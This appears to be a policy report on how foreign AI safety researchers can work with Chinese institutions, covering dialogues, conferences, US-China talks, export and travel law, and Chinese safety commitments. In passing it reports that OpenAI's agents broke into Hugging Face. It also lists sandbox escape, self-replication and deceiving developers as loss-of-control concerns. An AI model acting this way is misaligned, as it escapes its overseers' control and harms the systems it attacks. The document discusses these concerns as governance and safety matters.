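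Both men were reporting conversations, probably with different people. TC260's third framework discussed loss of control at length two months after the conference, which supports Triolo's account of the standards writers. Graylin's advice is probably still right for companies. A researcher could reasonably open with misuse when writing to a company and with loss of control when writing to someone at Zhou's or Zeng's institute.

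Several people also suggested to Graylin, unprompted, an international standard for testing AI safety, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. At one session a speaker argued that countries could cooperate without trusting each other if they agreed on practical matters such as how to classify and report an incident. The precedent was a 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for avoiding collisions at sea. Independent researchers could draft a common list of incident types without waiting for the American or Chinese government. But the people Graylin met doubted that the United States would keep its side of any agreement, so a draft from a third country might be better received.

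### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are much smaller. Since October 2023 they have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together for a few days at a time in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, organises them, and the scientists who have convened them include Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin.

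Participants in these meetings sign short statements. The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about its ability to do any of these things. The statement has no legal force, but some of its Chinese signatories advise the government, and a foreigner can cite it to them as something they have already accepted.

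The organisers choose the guests, mostly scientists with long track records, so an early-career researcher is unlikely to be invited. A better plan is to send a participant a short paper on a question the last statement left open, such as how to test whether a model has crossed one of the lines.

Singapore's government hosts a similar mix of people. In May 2026 it held a scientific exchange on AI safety that led to the *Singapore Consensus 2026*. Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions: Tse, Xue, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou. They served alongside Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading Western AI companies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute states that all contributors took part as individuals, so Zhou's name on the document doesn't commit his laboratory to anything. The exchange is easier for younger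 researchers to join than the Dialogues, because writing a long survey of research takes many contributors.

### Expert talks on security

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1 and talks between experts who don't officially represent them Track 2. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, an article by Kimmel, a former US diplomat, reports that Concordia AI has counted 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. Most are closed, and participants generally agree not to reveal who said what. That makes it easier for Chinese scholars to speak frankly but hard for outsiders to judge the results.

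The best-known dialogue is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS. It began with a focus on AI in national security, and its participants include former officials, retired officers and scholars. Its products include a shared glossary of AI terms, which is useful because negotiators who mean different things by "safety" or "autonomous" can talk for hours without agreeing on anything. The two institutions choose the participants, so a technical researcher would normally attend as a guest expert on a particular question or brief a regular member beforehand.

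CISS scholars also publish their ideas. Just before the US-China summit of May 2026, its deputy director, Xiao Qian, called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and proposed narrower work, including technical exchanges on safety tests, joint exercises and ways to communicate about AI incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggested extending the existing US-China understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises both proposals in English. CISS also has a podcast in which veterans of Track 2 talks discuss what the talks achieve, and a newcomer could learn from it what they care about.

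In February 2026, CISS, Concordia AI and four other groups held a workshop alongside the Munich Security Conference on preparing for and managing a crisis caused by advanced AI. The workshop has no known public report, so its value lies in the people who met there. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, also urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at Munich that month. In May, Xiao warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Managing AI crises became much more pressing in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

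A researcher who wants to attend the next such workshop could approach any of the hosts. The two Oxford hosts, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Oxford China Policy Lab, are the obvious choice for someone in Britain. The hosts would find a tested scenario, with a timetable of events and the decisions each government would face, more useful than another talk on why crisis management matters.

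### The World Internet Conference and the CAC

The World Internet Conference holds its main summit each November in Wuzhen, a town in Zhejiang province. It formally became an international organisation in July 2022 and has its headquarters in Beijing. Two of its six founders are close to the regulator. One is the national cybersecurity emergency team, which Sheehan places under the CAC, and the other is the centre that manages China's internet addresses. The founders also include Alibaba, Tencent and GSMA, the association of mobile operators.

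The CAC organises the World Internet Conference, according to AI Safety in China, and Sheehan also calls the CAC its host. Zhuang Rongwen became the conference organisation's first chairman in 2022, while he headed the CAC. The CAC's work is otherwise largely domestic, so it is fair to treat the conference as its main channel to the outside world.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh lead the safety programme of the conference's AI committee. The programme has published a list of 24 member organisations, including CAICT, Alibaba, Tencent and the CAC-managed China Cyberspace Security Association. Most are Chinese, but foreign organisations can evidently belong, since the members include the Cloud Security Alliance, an international industry group, and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. Four of the 12 invited experts come from outside China, two of them professors in Germany. The others include Qiao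 Yu of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Yang Yaodong of Peking University and Zhang Linghan.

Zeng is the central figure on the Chinese side. He leads the Beijing institute, works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and served on the UN's advisory body on AI. In Triolo's view, Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the systems for testing models, while Zeng's institute and Tsinghua work out which risks to test for and why. Zeng's group goes further than most in China in discussing catastrophic and even existential risks. In early 2026 it also released a tool for checking the security of the agent program OpenClaw. For a foreigner interested in loss of control, Zeng is one of the most promising contacts in Beijing.

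In November 2025 the programme released a report on the global governance of AI safety, with contributions from about 40 Chinese and foreign experts. The report warns of risks to international security and "even human survival". It proposes that the United Nations should be at the centre of three kinds of work:

- agreeing on which risks nobody could control, and jointly restricting some uses of AI in weapons
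- giving early warning across borders, with shared tests and testing platforms
- responding to emergencies, if necessary by suspending dangerous experiments and withdrawing models from use

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh were working on a second report by March 2026. According to the World Internet Conference, they presented its outline to more than 50 experts at a meeting in Beijing, which some attended online. Xue took part as an adviser to the committee. Others came from the OECD, UNESCO, CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the model developer MiniMax. The drafters promised to incorporate the experts' suggestions into the outline, and the organisers planned to publish the findings at the 2026 Wuzhen summit as the first of an annual series. A foreigner who could comment at that stage had a real chance of changing the text, which is rare in anything connected with the CAC.

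It is harder to tell whether the reports influence the regulator. CAC officials must know about them, since the CAC runs the event where the programme releases them. AI Safety in China says the first report could shape the CAC's views because the two organisations are so close. But it also found that the official accounts of the 2025 summit's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. No CAC rule is known to cite the report. TC260's third framework, written under the CAC's guidance ten months later, also calls for agreed rules on catastrophic risks, but its drafters could have taken that idea from many other sources.

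Foreigners should also expect the conference to quote them by name in its articles. In April 2026 the World Internet Conference (2026) quoted Sam Daws, an adviser to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, as saying that EU, US and Chinese legislation was highly similar on testing, safe deployment and monitoring. That overstates the similarity, since the United States had no general federal law on testing frontier models, and it suits China's message that the world is converging on common rules. Daws may well have said more than the article used, so anyone who gives an interview there should keep a copy of their full remarks.

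Even so, the programme deserves more attention from foreign safety researchers than it gets. Its foreign co-leader answers emails in English, its yearly document needs contributors, and it has a direct institutional tie to the agency that decides which chatbots may be released to the Chinese public. A researcher could write to Ó hÉigeartaigh and offer a few pages on one topic, such as how to decide whether an AI incident in one country calls for a warning to others.

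### The US-China government dialogue

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reports that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation, which also included the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the office of the party's foreign affairs commission. Sheehan believes the American side consisted of the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and then the formal talks lapsed for two years.

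After Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that he and Xi had agreed to start a new dialogue on AI between their governments, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists, and could start within four to eight weeks. In September, shortly before another summit, Kimmel still found few public details about the talks, but officials discussed AI during trade consultations just before that summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

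At the Washington summit in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to the term. The Chinese foreign ministry continued to call it AI.

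No government session is publicly known for October, but China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a discussion at Brookings that month about what the dialogue could usefully do. On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, which is close to what many safety researchers want from the talks. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

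Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but the claim comes from the American side. In Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. It is also unclear whether officials held the exchange on testing that Bessent had promised. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

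### Do official talks help researchers?

Researchers have had no direct say in the official talks so far. Every known member of the 2024 delegations represented a government or party body, and Bessent's leading role in 2026 has tied the new dialogue to trade officials. Kimmel wants the US government to ask for public comments on what the AI dialogue should cover, as it did for the Board of Trade that the two countries set up after the May summit. American researchers, and perhaps those from other countries, could then respond, but no request for comments on the AI dialogue is known. Researchers in Britain or Singapore have even less access, because their governments aren't part of the talks.

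Experts can still influence official talks indirectly. The CISS-Brookings dialogue helped prepare the 2024 meeting. Xiao proposed a way of communicating about AI incidents in May 2026, and the two governments announced one in September. She may have helped put the idea on the agenda, but Cai made a similar suggestion that month, and the World Internet Conference report had called for international emergency procedures in 2025. The Hugging Face attack would have made the need clear to officials anyway.

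Kimmel also has some evidence of why officials don't always listen. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in Track 2 work or AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. The former officials thought only two had a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly everything. The topics that rated best on feasibility and importance combined included chemical, biological and nuclear threats, safeguards against biological misuse, and the danger from non-state actors.

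Kimmel's sample of thirteen people, found through personal contacts and referrals, is small and unrepresentative, and it includes no Chinese officials. But the gap between the groups is plausible, because the former officials had watched earlier talks collapse over unrelated crises, such as House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. People like them also decide what goes on an agenda, so a researcher who wants a topic in the official talks would do well to explain what could be finished before the next crisis.

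Some analysts expect little from the governments. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith and that Washington should combine narrow talks with as much pressure as possible on chip exports. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is less hostile but warns that a leaders' agreement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can test models, set thresholds and act on the results. The incident channel fits that description so far, since it has no announced staff or thresholds.

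This weakness is a reason to keep the expert channels going. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* argued in 2024 that unofficial talks could achieve much more than official ones, which politics would always constrain. According to a 2026 commentary published by Tsinghua CISS, experts have already discussed many of the technical questions, in the International Dialogues and elsewhere, and the main obstacle is political. If so, another expert meeting on the same questions won't remove that obstacle, but it may give officials a worked-out proposal to use when the politics improve.

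There is little sign that official talks have drawn people away from expert ones. Track 2 work continued through the two years when the governments held no formal talks on AI, and the Singapore exchange took place the same week China confirmed the new dialogue. Official approval may even help, because a Chinese professor can more safely accept an invitation to discuss a subject that Xi has discussed with Trump. The greater risk is that the official agenda narrows the unofficial one. If hosts and funders come to favour hotlines and military AI, a researcher who wants to compare tests for deception may find fewer meetings that cover them. That researcher would probably do better at Concordia AI's forum or in Zeng's programme than at a dialogue designed to inform the next summit.

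## Which laws and security rules limit contact?

No Chinese or American law generally forbids foreign safety researchers from talking to the bodies covered here, speaking at their events or writing papers with their staff. The legal limits apply mostly to money, unpublished data, model weights and equipment that cross the border. BAAI is the hardest partner for Americans because it is on the US Entity List. Several of the rules changed in autumn 2026, so anyone planning more than a conversation should ask their university's export control office first.

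### Grants and foreign charities

China's law on foreign non-governmental organisations, in force since 2017, covers foundations, think tanks and other non-profit bodies set up abroad. Before such a body does anything in mainland China, it must register an office there or file a temporary activity with the police. A temporary activity can last up to a year and needs a Chinese partner, which obtains any approvals and files the papers at least 15 days before the start. The partner must be a state agency, a public institution such as a university, or a registered social organisation. A Chinese company doesn't qualify, so whether a social enterprise can be the partner depends on how it is registered.

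The law also prohibits a London foundation from sending a Beijing professor a grant for a safety benchmark, and the professor from accepting it, unless the foundation has an office in China or has made a filing with the authorities. The police can confiscate the money and, in serious cases, detain those responsible for up to ten days.

Foreign universities have more freedom because Article 53 sets separate rules for foreign schools and scientific or engineering research institutions working with their Chinese counterparts. A computer science department can therefore usually start a project with Tsinghua without filing with the police. An independent policy think tank can't rely on this exception, and a safety charity that does both technical and policy work should get legal advice.

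### What visitors can ask for

The revised counter-espionage law of July 2023 extended the definition of spying beyond state secrets and intelligence to include obtaining other documents, data or materials "related to national security and interests", a phrase the law doesn't define. Officers can inspect electronic devices, and the authorities can deport foreigners who break the law and bar them from returning for up to ten years.

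Published papers, public talks and drafts open for comment are fairly safe subjects. Visitors shouldn't ask for unpublished drafts of standards or the internal memos that professors send to officials, or ask about weaknesses in a model that a ministry uses. A Chinese colleague who offers any of this may be taking a greater risk than the visitor.

There is no well-known case of China detaining a foreign AI safety researcher, but it has detained scholars in other fields. Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad* reports that China detained Min Zin, a US citizen and expert on Myanmar, in 2026 on allegations of endangering national security. The US government calls his detention wrongful and warns travellers that China can also stop foreigners from leaving.

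New border rules, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. They make Chinese institutions responsible for the truth of their invitation letters, with fines of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan for false ones. A foreigner who lies in a visa application can be barred for one to five years. A researcher who plans to interview officials after a conference should therefore make sure that both the letter and the application mention the interviews. The order also requires border officials to enforce entry bans on foreigners whom China has sanctioned. These bans can affect researchers, since China sanctioned the German think tank MERICS in 2021.

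### Data and technology leaving China

Test results can usually leave China without special approval. Under rules that the CAC issued in March 2024, data from academic cooperation is exempt from the main export procedures if it contains no personal information or "important data". Researchers don't have to treat data as important unless the authorities have told them to or have publicly classified it as important. The exemption should cover a table of model scores but not the health records of Chinese volunteers.

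The rules on technology are less settled. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control catalogue. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six that would be banned from export and 17 that would need a licence. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, still described the list as a draft on 20 November. But exporters must already register their exports, including transfers that were under way on 16 October. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies to check existing research contracts for anything they still have to deliver.

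Developers would need a licence to export a large model's weights, private source code and other core technology if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, used at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations in training, or ranks in the world's top ten. ChinaTalk found four Chinese models above the parameter threshold and none above the training threshold. The top-ten condition is vague and can include safety rankings. Read literally, it could require a developer to get a licence because its model did well in a safety test.

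The draft would also ban exports of certain AI hacking technology. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists escaping from sandboxes (closed test environments) and self-replication among the abilities the ban would cover. Foreign researchers study the same abilities as signs of loss of control, so a Chinese laboratory might be unable to send them an unpublished system with these abilities.

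Several exemptions would help researchers. The controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. They also would not cover using a restricted model through an API, which lets outsiders send it questions without receiving its weights. According to a Commerce Ministry statement in etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026), joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards would qualify for automatic licences, which are granted more or less on application. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat these arrangements as exemptions before the final catalogue appears. It is also unclear how the rules apply to a joint project before its results are published. Releasing the method and code early would shorten that period.

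### Travel limits on Chinese experts

Under Article 4 of Order 841, ministries can stop Chinese citizens, including researchers, from leaving the country if they break technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit for these bans, though it limits the other exit bans it creates to three years. The authorities must normally give reasons in writing, but they can withhold notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

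Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, point out that a ban under the rule requires a violation and that a person's job or employer is not enough. The rule's text supports them. China's immigration agency also told the state newspaper Global Times that the rules wouldn't restrict normal activities. Some news reports make the rule sound broader than it is. Outlook India, for example, describes it as covering people who merely possess sensitive knowledge.

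Still, officials have wide discretion. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, said people could easily face exit bans without the promised safeguards because China defines national security so broadly, ETV Bharat reported. No implementing rules had appeared when National Law Review published *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026). A Chinese partner who seems overly cautious about sharing code may have good reason.

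China also restricts foreign travel for some people who have broken no rule. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some founders, researchers and executives at firms including Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad. In September, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that some spouses and children need approval too, even for short trips.

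Both reports come from Bloomberg and rely on unnamed sources, and MIIT didn't respond to Bloomberg's questions. Neither report gives the number of people affected or mentions safety researchers or the institutes covered here. But prominent university researchers and executives of state firms have faced travel restrictions for years.

Foreign hosts should ask whether a Chinese guest can travel before they book a venue. A guest who needs approval to travel to California would also need it for Singapore, though it may be easier to get, since Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers in 2025 to avoid the United States. Meeting in China or online avoids the need for travel approval.

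### BAAI and the US Entity List

The US Commerce Department listed BAAI in March 2025, accusing a group of organisations that included BAAI of helping to develop advanced AI and chips for users close to the Chinese military. BAAI rejected the accusation and asked to be taken off the list. Anyone who wants to send BAAI an item covered by the US Export Administration Regulations now needs a licence, which the department will normally refuse.

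The regulations cover most American goods, software and technical information anywhere in the world. They don't cover published material or the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists intend to publish and share widely. An American can therefore give a public talk at BAAI's conference, discuss published papers, argue about policy and co-author an openly published paper. The listing isn't a financial sanction, so it doesn't forbid paying a conference fee.

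Sending BAAI a laptop, a graphics chip, private source code or an unpublished set of test questions normally requires a licence, even if the item is too ordinary to need one for most other Chinese institutions. Explaining unpublished technical details in conversation can also count as exporting them. The safest approach is to publish material before discussing it.

None of the other main bodies covered here (TC260, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua and Peking University) is known to be on the Entity List. But working with an unlisted body can involve contact with a listed one. BAAI, which is listed, belongs to CnAISDA, so an American who emails a private test set to all the network's members may need a licence. Huawei, which helps to draft TC260 documents, is also listed, as is Zhipu (now Z.AI), which worked with Concordia AI on a safety framework. The US government's online screening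 list shows who is currently listed. The US suspended the rule covering companies at least half owned by listed entities only until 9 November 2026, so anyone dealing with a subsidiary should also check whether that rule is back in force.

### American funding, visas and proposed bans

American researchers with federal grants must disclose foreign posts and support, and people in certain foreign talent programmes can't receive the money. A paid position at a Chinese university therefore needs much more checking than an unpaid lecture. NASA generally can't fund joint work with Chinese institutions. An executive order of May 2025 also required agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research (work that can make a germ more infectious or more harmful) in China.

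Chinese visitors may have trouble getting into the United States. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars many graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. The government hasn't published a full list of those institutions, so a host can't be sure in advance that a guest will get a visa.

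Congress has considered much stricter limits. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban Americans from doing AI research in China or with many Chinese institutions. It does not appear to have become law. Later that year, the House of Representatives added the SAFE Research Act to its defence bill. The act would have denied federal science funding to researchers with recent ties to a broad range of Chinese institutions, and co-authorship could have counted as a tie. Congress left it out of the final defence law. If Congress revives the proposal, work that is legal today could make a researcher ineligible for later grants.

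Access to American models can also change suddenly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and later lifted the restriction, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*. This Vietnamese regional report gives few details. A joint project that depends on one American model should have a substitute ready.

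### Britain and the European Union

Britain and the EU have no direct equivalent of BAAI's listing. A British researcher can send BAAI a British-made test set without a licence, unless the material is on a control list or there is concern about weapons or military use. But American software or technology on the researcher's computer may fall under US rules.

In Britain, many foreign researchers, including Chinese ones, need clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they can work on sensitive subjects at a university. A government team also advises universities on risky collaborations. The EU excludes Chinese organisations from "innovation actions", the part of its Horizon Europe research programme closest to commercial products. Neither the British nor the EU rules prevent researchers from writing an ordinary joint paper.

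### A joint test for biological misuse

Suppose a researcher at a US university and Shanghai AI Laboratory want to test whether AI models help people make biological weapons. The laboratory has already run such tests with Concordia AI. The researcher and the laboratory plan to publish their methods and overall results.

| Step | Chinese rules | US rules | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss published tests and agree on scoring | No permission normally needed | No licence needed | Open |
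| Test open-weight models separately and exchange scores | Scores normally exempt from data export procedures; ethics review may apply | Fundamental research if meant for publication | Open after any ethics review |
| Test an unreleased Chinese model | API use outside the proposed controls; sending weights may require registration now and a licence later | No licence normally needed to receive it | Ask the developer; use an API |
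| See whether a model helps volunteers | Ethics review and personal data rules | University ethics review | Needs permission |
| Pay the laboratory from a US charity | Registered office or police filing | Funder's own checks | Needs permission |
| Exchange secret questions with dangerous details | Controls on biological technology may apply | A licence may be needed | Unwise |
| Check the answers using dangerous germs | Biosafety approvals; proposed ban on exporting gain-of-function technology | Limits on federal funding and biological exports | Unwise |

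A responsible team would keep the most dangerous questions secret, because publishing them could help an attacker. But the exemption for fundamental research covers only material that researchers intend to publish, so withholding the questions may bring them back under export control. The American may then need a licence to send them to Shanghai, depending on their content. Instructions for producing a listed pathogen could well need one, while an ordinary question about laboratory equipment probably wouldn't. If the partner were BAAI, even the ordinary private question would normally need a licence.

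The researchers can avoid most of this by publishing a common set of harmless questions that test similar skills, such as finding mistakes in a protocol for a safe organism. Each side would also write its own dangerous questions and share only the refusal rates and margins of error. These results would be less comparable, because one side's questions might be harder. Results on the common set would help show how much of any difference came from the models.

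The Chinese laboratory should run the Chinese models and the American university the American ones. Then neither has to send weights to the other, and the Chinese team doesn't have to use American services that exclude China. They should also agree before testing that, if a model gives dangerous help, they will tell its developer privately and delay naming the model until the developer has had time to improve the safeguards. With an open-weight model, though, users can keep running the unsafe version.

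### The security case against contact

Even a legal project can do harm, because safety research can teach people how to make AI more capable. To find out whether a model can write a cyberattack, testers try to get its best performance, and their techniques could help an attacker. Collaborating on published tests adds little risk, since they are already available to everyone, including the Chinese military. The greater risk is that experts working side by side pass on practical skills. A joint project on how to score refusals carries much less of this risk than one on how to get the most out of a hacking agent.

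Military ties are a second concern. The clearest example is Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-funded institute in Shenzhen whose record makes it look like a natural partner. It supplies computing power to other researchers, including for two of China's most advanced models in 2021. Its director, Gao Wen, has warned in a party newspaper about losing control of AI, and its staff have published on watermarks and on aligning models with people's differing preferences.

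But the laboratory is also one of China's main cyber ranges, where people practise attacking and defending computer systems, and it has a formal partnership with the military's National University of Defense Technology. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* concluded that these links made it less suitable for international work, though it might be well placed to test the cyber risks of AI. The review advised AI safety institutes to consider carefully whether to work with the laboratory, but didn't tell them to avoid it altogether. This caution is persuasive for cyber tests, because some of the laboratory's work is probably for attack and a foreigner couldn't control who used the results, but it is a less persuasive reason to avoid hearing Gao speak about loss of control at a public conference.

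Supporters of contact can point out that much of Chinese science has some link to the military, so refusing every such link would end cooperation even on shared dangers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, for example, rates Tsinghua as very high risk because of its defence research. A foreign university could reasonably work with Xue Lan's policy institute there and refuse a project with a defence laboratory on the same campus. It would need to check the particular group, its funders and the likely uses of the work rather than rely on the university's name alone.

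Researchers may also end up helping censorship, because safety methods and tests can be used for political control. The 2024 review advised against the CAC as a partner mainly for this reason. It warned that technical cooperation would be especially likely to contribute directly to human rights abuses if it gave the CAC dual-use technology. Unlike the American and British institutes of the time, the CAC also had regulatory powers.

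The CAC can keep a dangerous model off the market, so foreign researchers have good reason to want its officials to understand loss of control and biological misuse. They can explain published evidence, comment on a test for biological risks or help write a format for reporting incidents without giving the agency better filters. They should turn down work on general methods for detecting or suppressing unwanted speech, even if the project is called safety and even though China has censored the internet for decades without their help.

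## Have foreign safety ideas changed Chinese policy?

Foreign ideas have shaped at least one Chinese institution and one set of company promises, but there is little evidence that they have changed a binding rule on frontier risks. China would probably not have founded CnAISDA if Britain and the United States hadn't set up AI safety institutes first. The safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 borrow from foreign texts. In both cases, the Chinese version left out what would have restrained developers most. China's leaders now talk about losing control of AI, but it is unclear how much foreigners, or the Chinese experts who meet those foreigners, influenced this.

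### From Bletchley to Paris

Chinese scientists warned about advanced AI alongside foreign colleagues before any country had an AI safety institute. In May 2023, several of them signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, which compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November, China attended the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the same summit.

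China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and former AI researcher. According to Sheehan, China's leaders believed they had been invited at the last minute, which may help explain why they later worried about being left out of the next international group.

Several Chinese panellists publicly welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute in response to Max Tegmark at BAAI's conference in June 2024. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month, so Tegmark was not the only person considering something similar.

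Several groups then seemed to be competing to become China's national AI safety institute (AISI). Singer and colleagues describe new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese AISI. In September 2024, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough equivalent of the foreign institutes. Five months later, CnAISDA launched under a Chinese name that translates literally as the name on Zeng's slide. Zeng may have supplied the name or already known what officials were planning.

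Sheehan gives the most specific account of foreign pressure. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was to meet for the first time in November 2024, with the United States as host, and China didn't want to be left out. People involved in international AI policy told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Some leading Chinese experts who cared about safety then began pressing the government to create one. Parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of it through the late summer and autumn, and the government chose an association of existing organisations. The account is in a footnote and doesn't say who gave or received the advice, but it fits the dates of the rival bids.

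The decision came too late for the November meeting. CnAISDA debuted at the Paris summit in February 2025. China had received an early, leader-level invitation to the summit, and this time it sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, as Xi's special representative.

### Why China wanted an institute

Concern about AI safety inside China came before the foreign institutes. Singer and colleagues trace technical experts' concern to the late 2010s, and the 2021 ethical norms already included the principle that AI should stay under human control. This early concern explains why people like Andrew Yao and Xue Lan wanted an institute, but not why the government agreed when it did or why it created the kind of body it did. A government worried mainly about Chinese companies' models would have set up a body with engineers and the means to test those models, but CnAISDA has neither.

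The wish for a seat in international talks explains both the timing and the result. Singer and colleagues also think this was probably the government's main reason for backing CnAISDA. The reason still applied after China missed the November meeting, because ten jurisdictions had launched institutes by the time of the Paris summit and a Chinese counterpart could still hope to deal with them.

There is little sign that companies pushed for CnAISDA. No account of its founding describes them lobbying for it, and none of its eight members is a company, though commercial developers had good reason to prefer an association without testers to a British-style institute.

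CnAISDA's structure could also have come from abroad, since Canada, France and India had spread the role of an AISI over several existing bodies. However, a network also saved the government from choosing between Beijing and Shanghai, and the government might have set one up for that reason alone. The launch document is clearer evidence that the founders had studied foreign institutes. It describes those institutes' work as evaluation, research and standards, much the same three functions that Britain gave its own institute in 2023, yet the founders gave CnAISDA a different job.

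Scientists who had worried for years most likely got an association because foreigners gave the Chinese government a diplomatic reason to agree to it. The foreign example was probably necessary, but it didn't persuade China to set up a national testing institute.

### The Seoul and Chinese commitments compared

Company promises can be compared more closely because both texts are public. The UK and Republic of Korea governments published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 21 May 2024 with 16 signatories, only one of which, Zhipu (now Z.ai), was a Chinese developer. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the people behind the commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit.

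On 24 December 2024, 17 companies signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). The signatories included Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible staff | Assign roles and resources | Name a leader and form a specialist team | Kept and made more specific |
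| Testing by attack | Look for severe and novel threats, with outside help | Test before each release or update; stress fields such as health care, finance and law | Method kept, target changed |
| Limits on risk | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, with advice from trusted outsiders | Set "realistic" risk baselines | Weakened |
| Crossing a limit | Don't develop or deploy the model if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough | No equivalent | Dropped |
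| Safety framework | Publish one by the Paris summit | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Outside scrutiny | Explain the part that outsiders play; tell governments more than the public | General promise to accept oversight | Mostly dropped |
| Public information | Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Report capabilities, limitations and applicable fields | Almost copied |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect data and infrastructure | Changed |
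| Open-source models | No equivalent | Take appropriate safety measures | Added |
| Research | Study risks to society; help with the world's greatest challenges | Study agents and robots; help with society's most pressing challenges | Partly copied |

Singer found "sometimes identical language" in the two documents and concluded that Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese text. The comparison mostly supports him, but the closest matches tend to come from Seoul's opening list of existing good practices. The Chinese text overlaps much less with the eight numbered paragraphs, which contained Seoul's distinctive elements, especially the thresholds.

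That opening list also largely repeats earlier promises, which the White House obtained from American companies in July 2023, including one to help address society's greatest challenges. The AIIA's drafters could have taken this phrase from Washington as easily as from Seoul. They had also been collecting examples of good practice since March 2024, under headings that match a British list. Foreign influence is very likely, but we can't tell from the wording alone which foreign text it came from.

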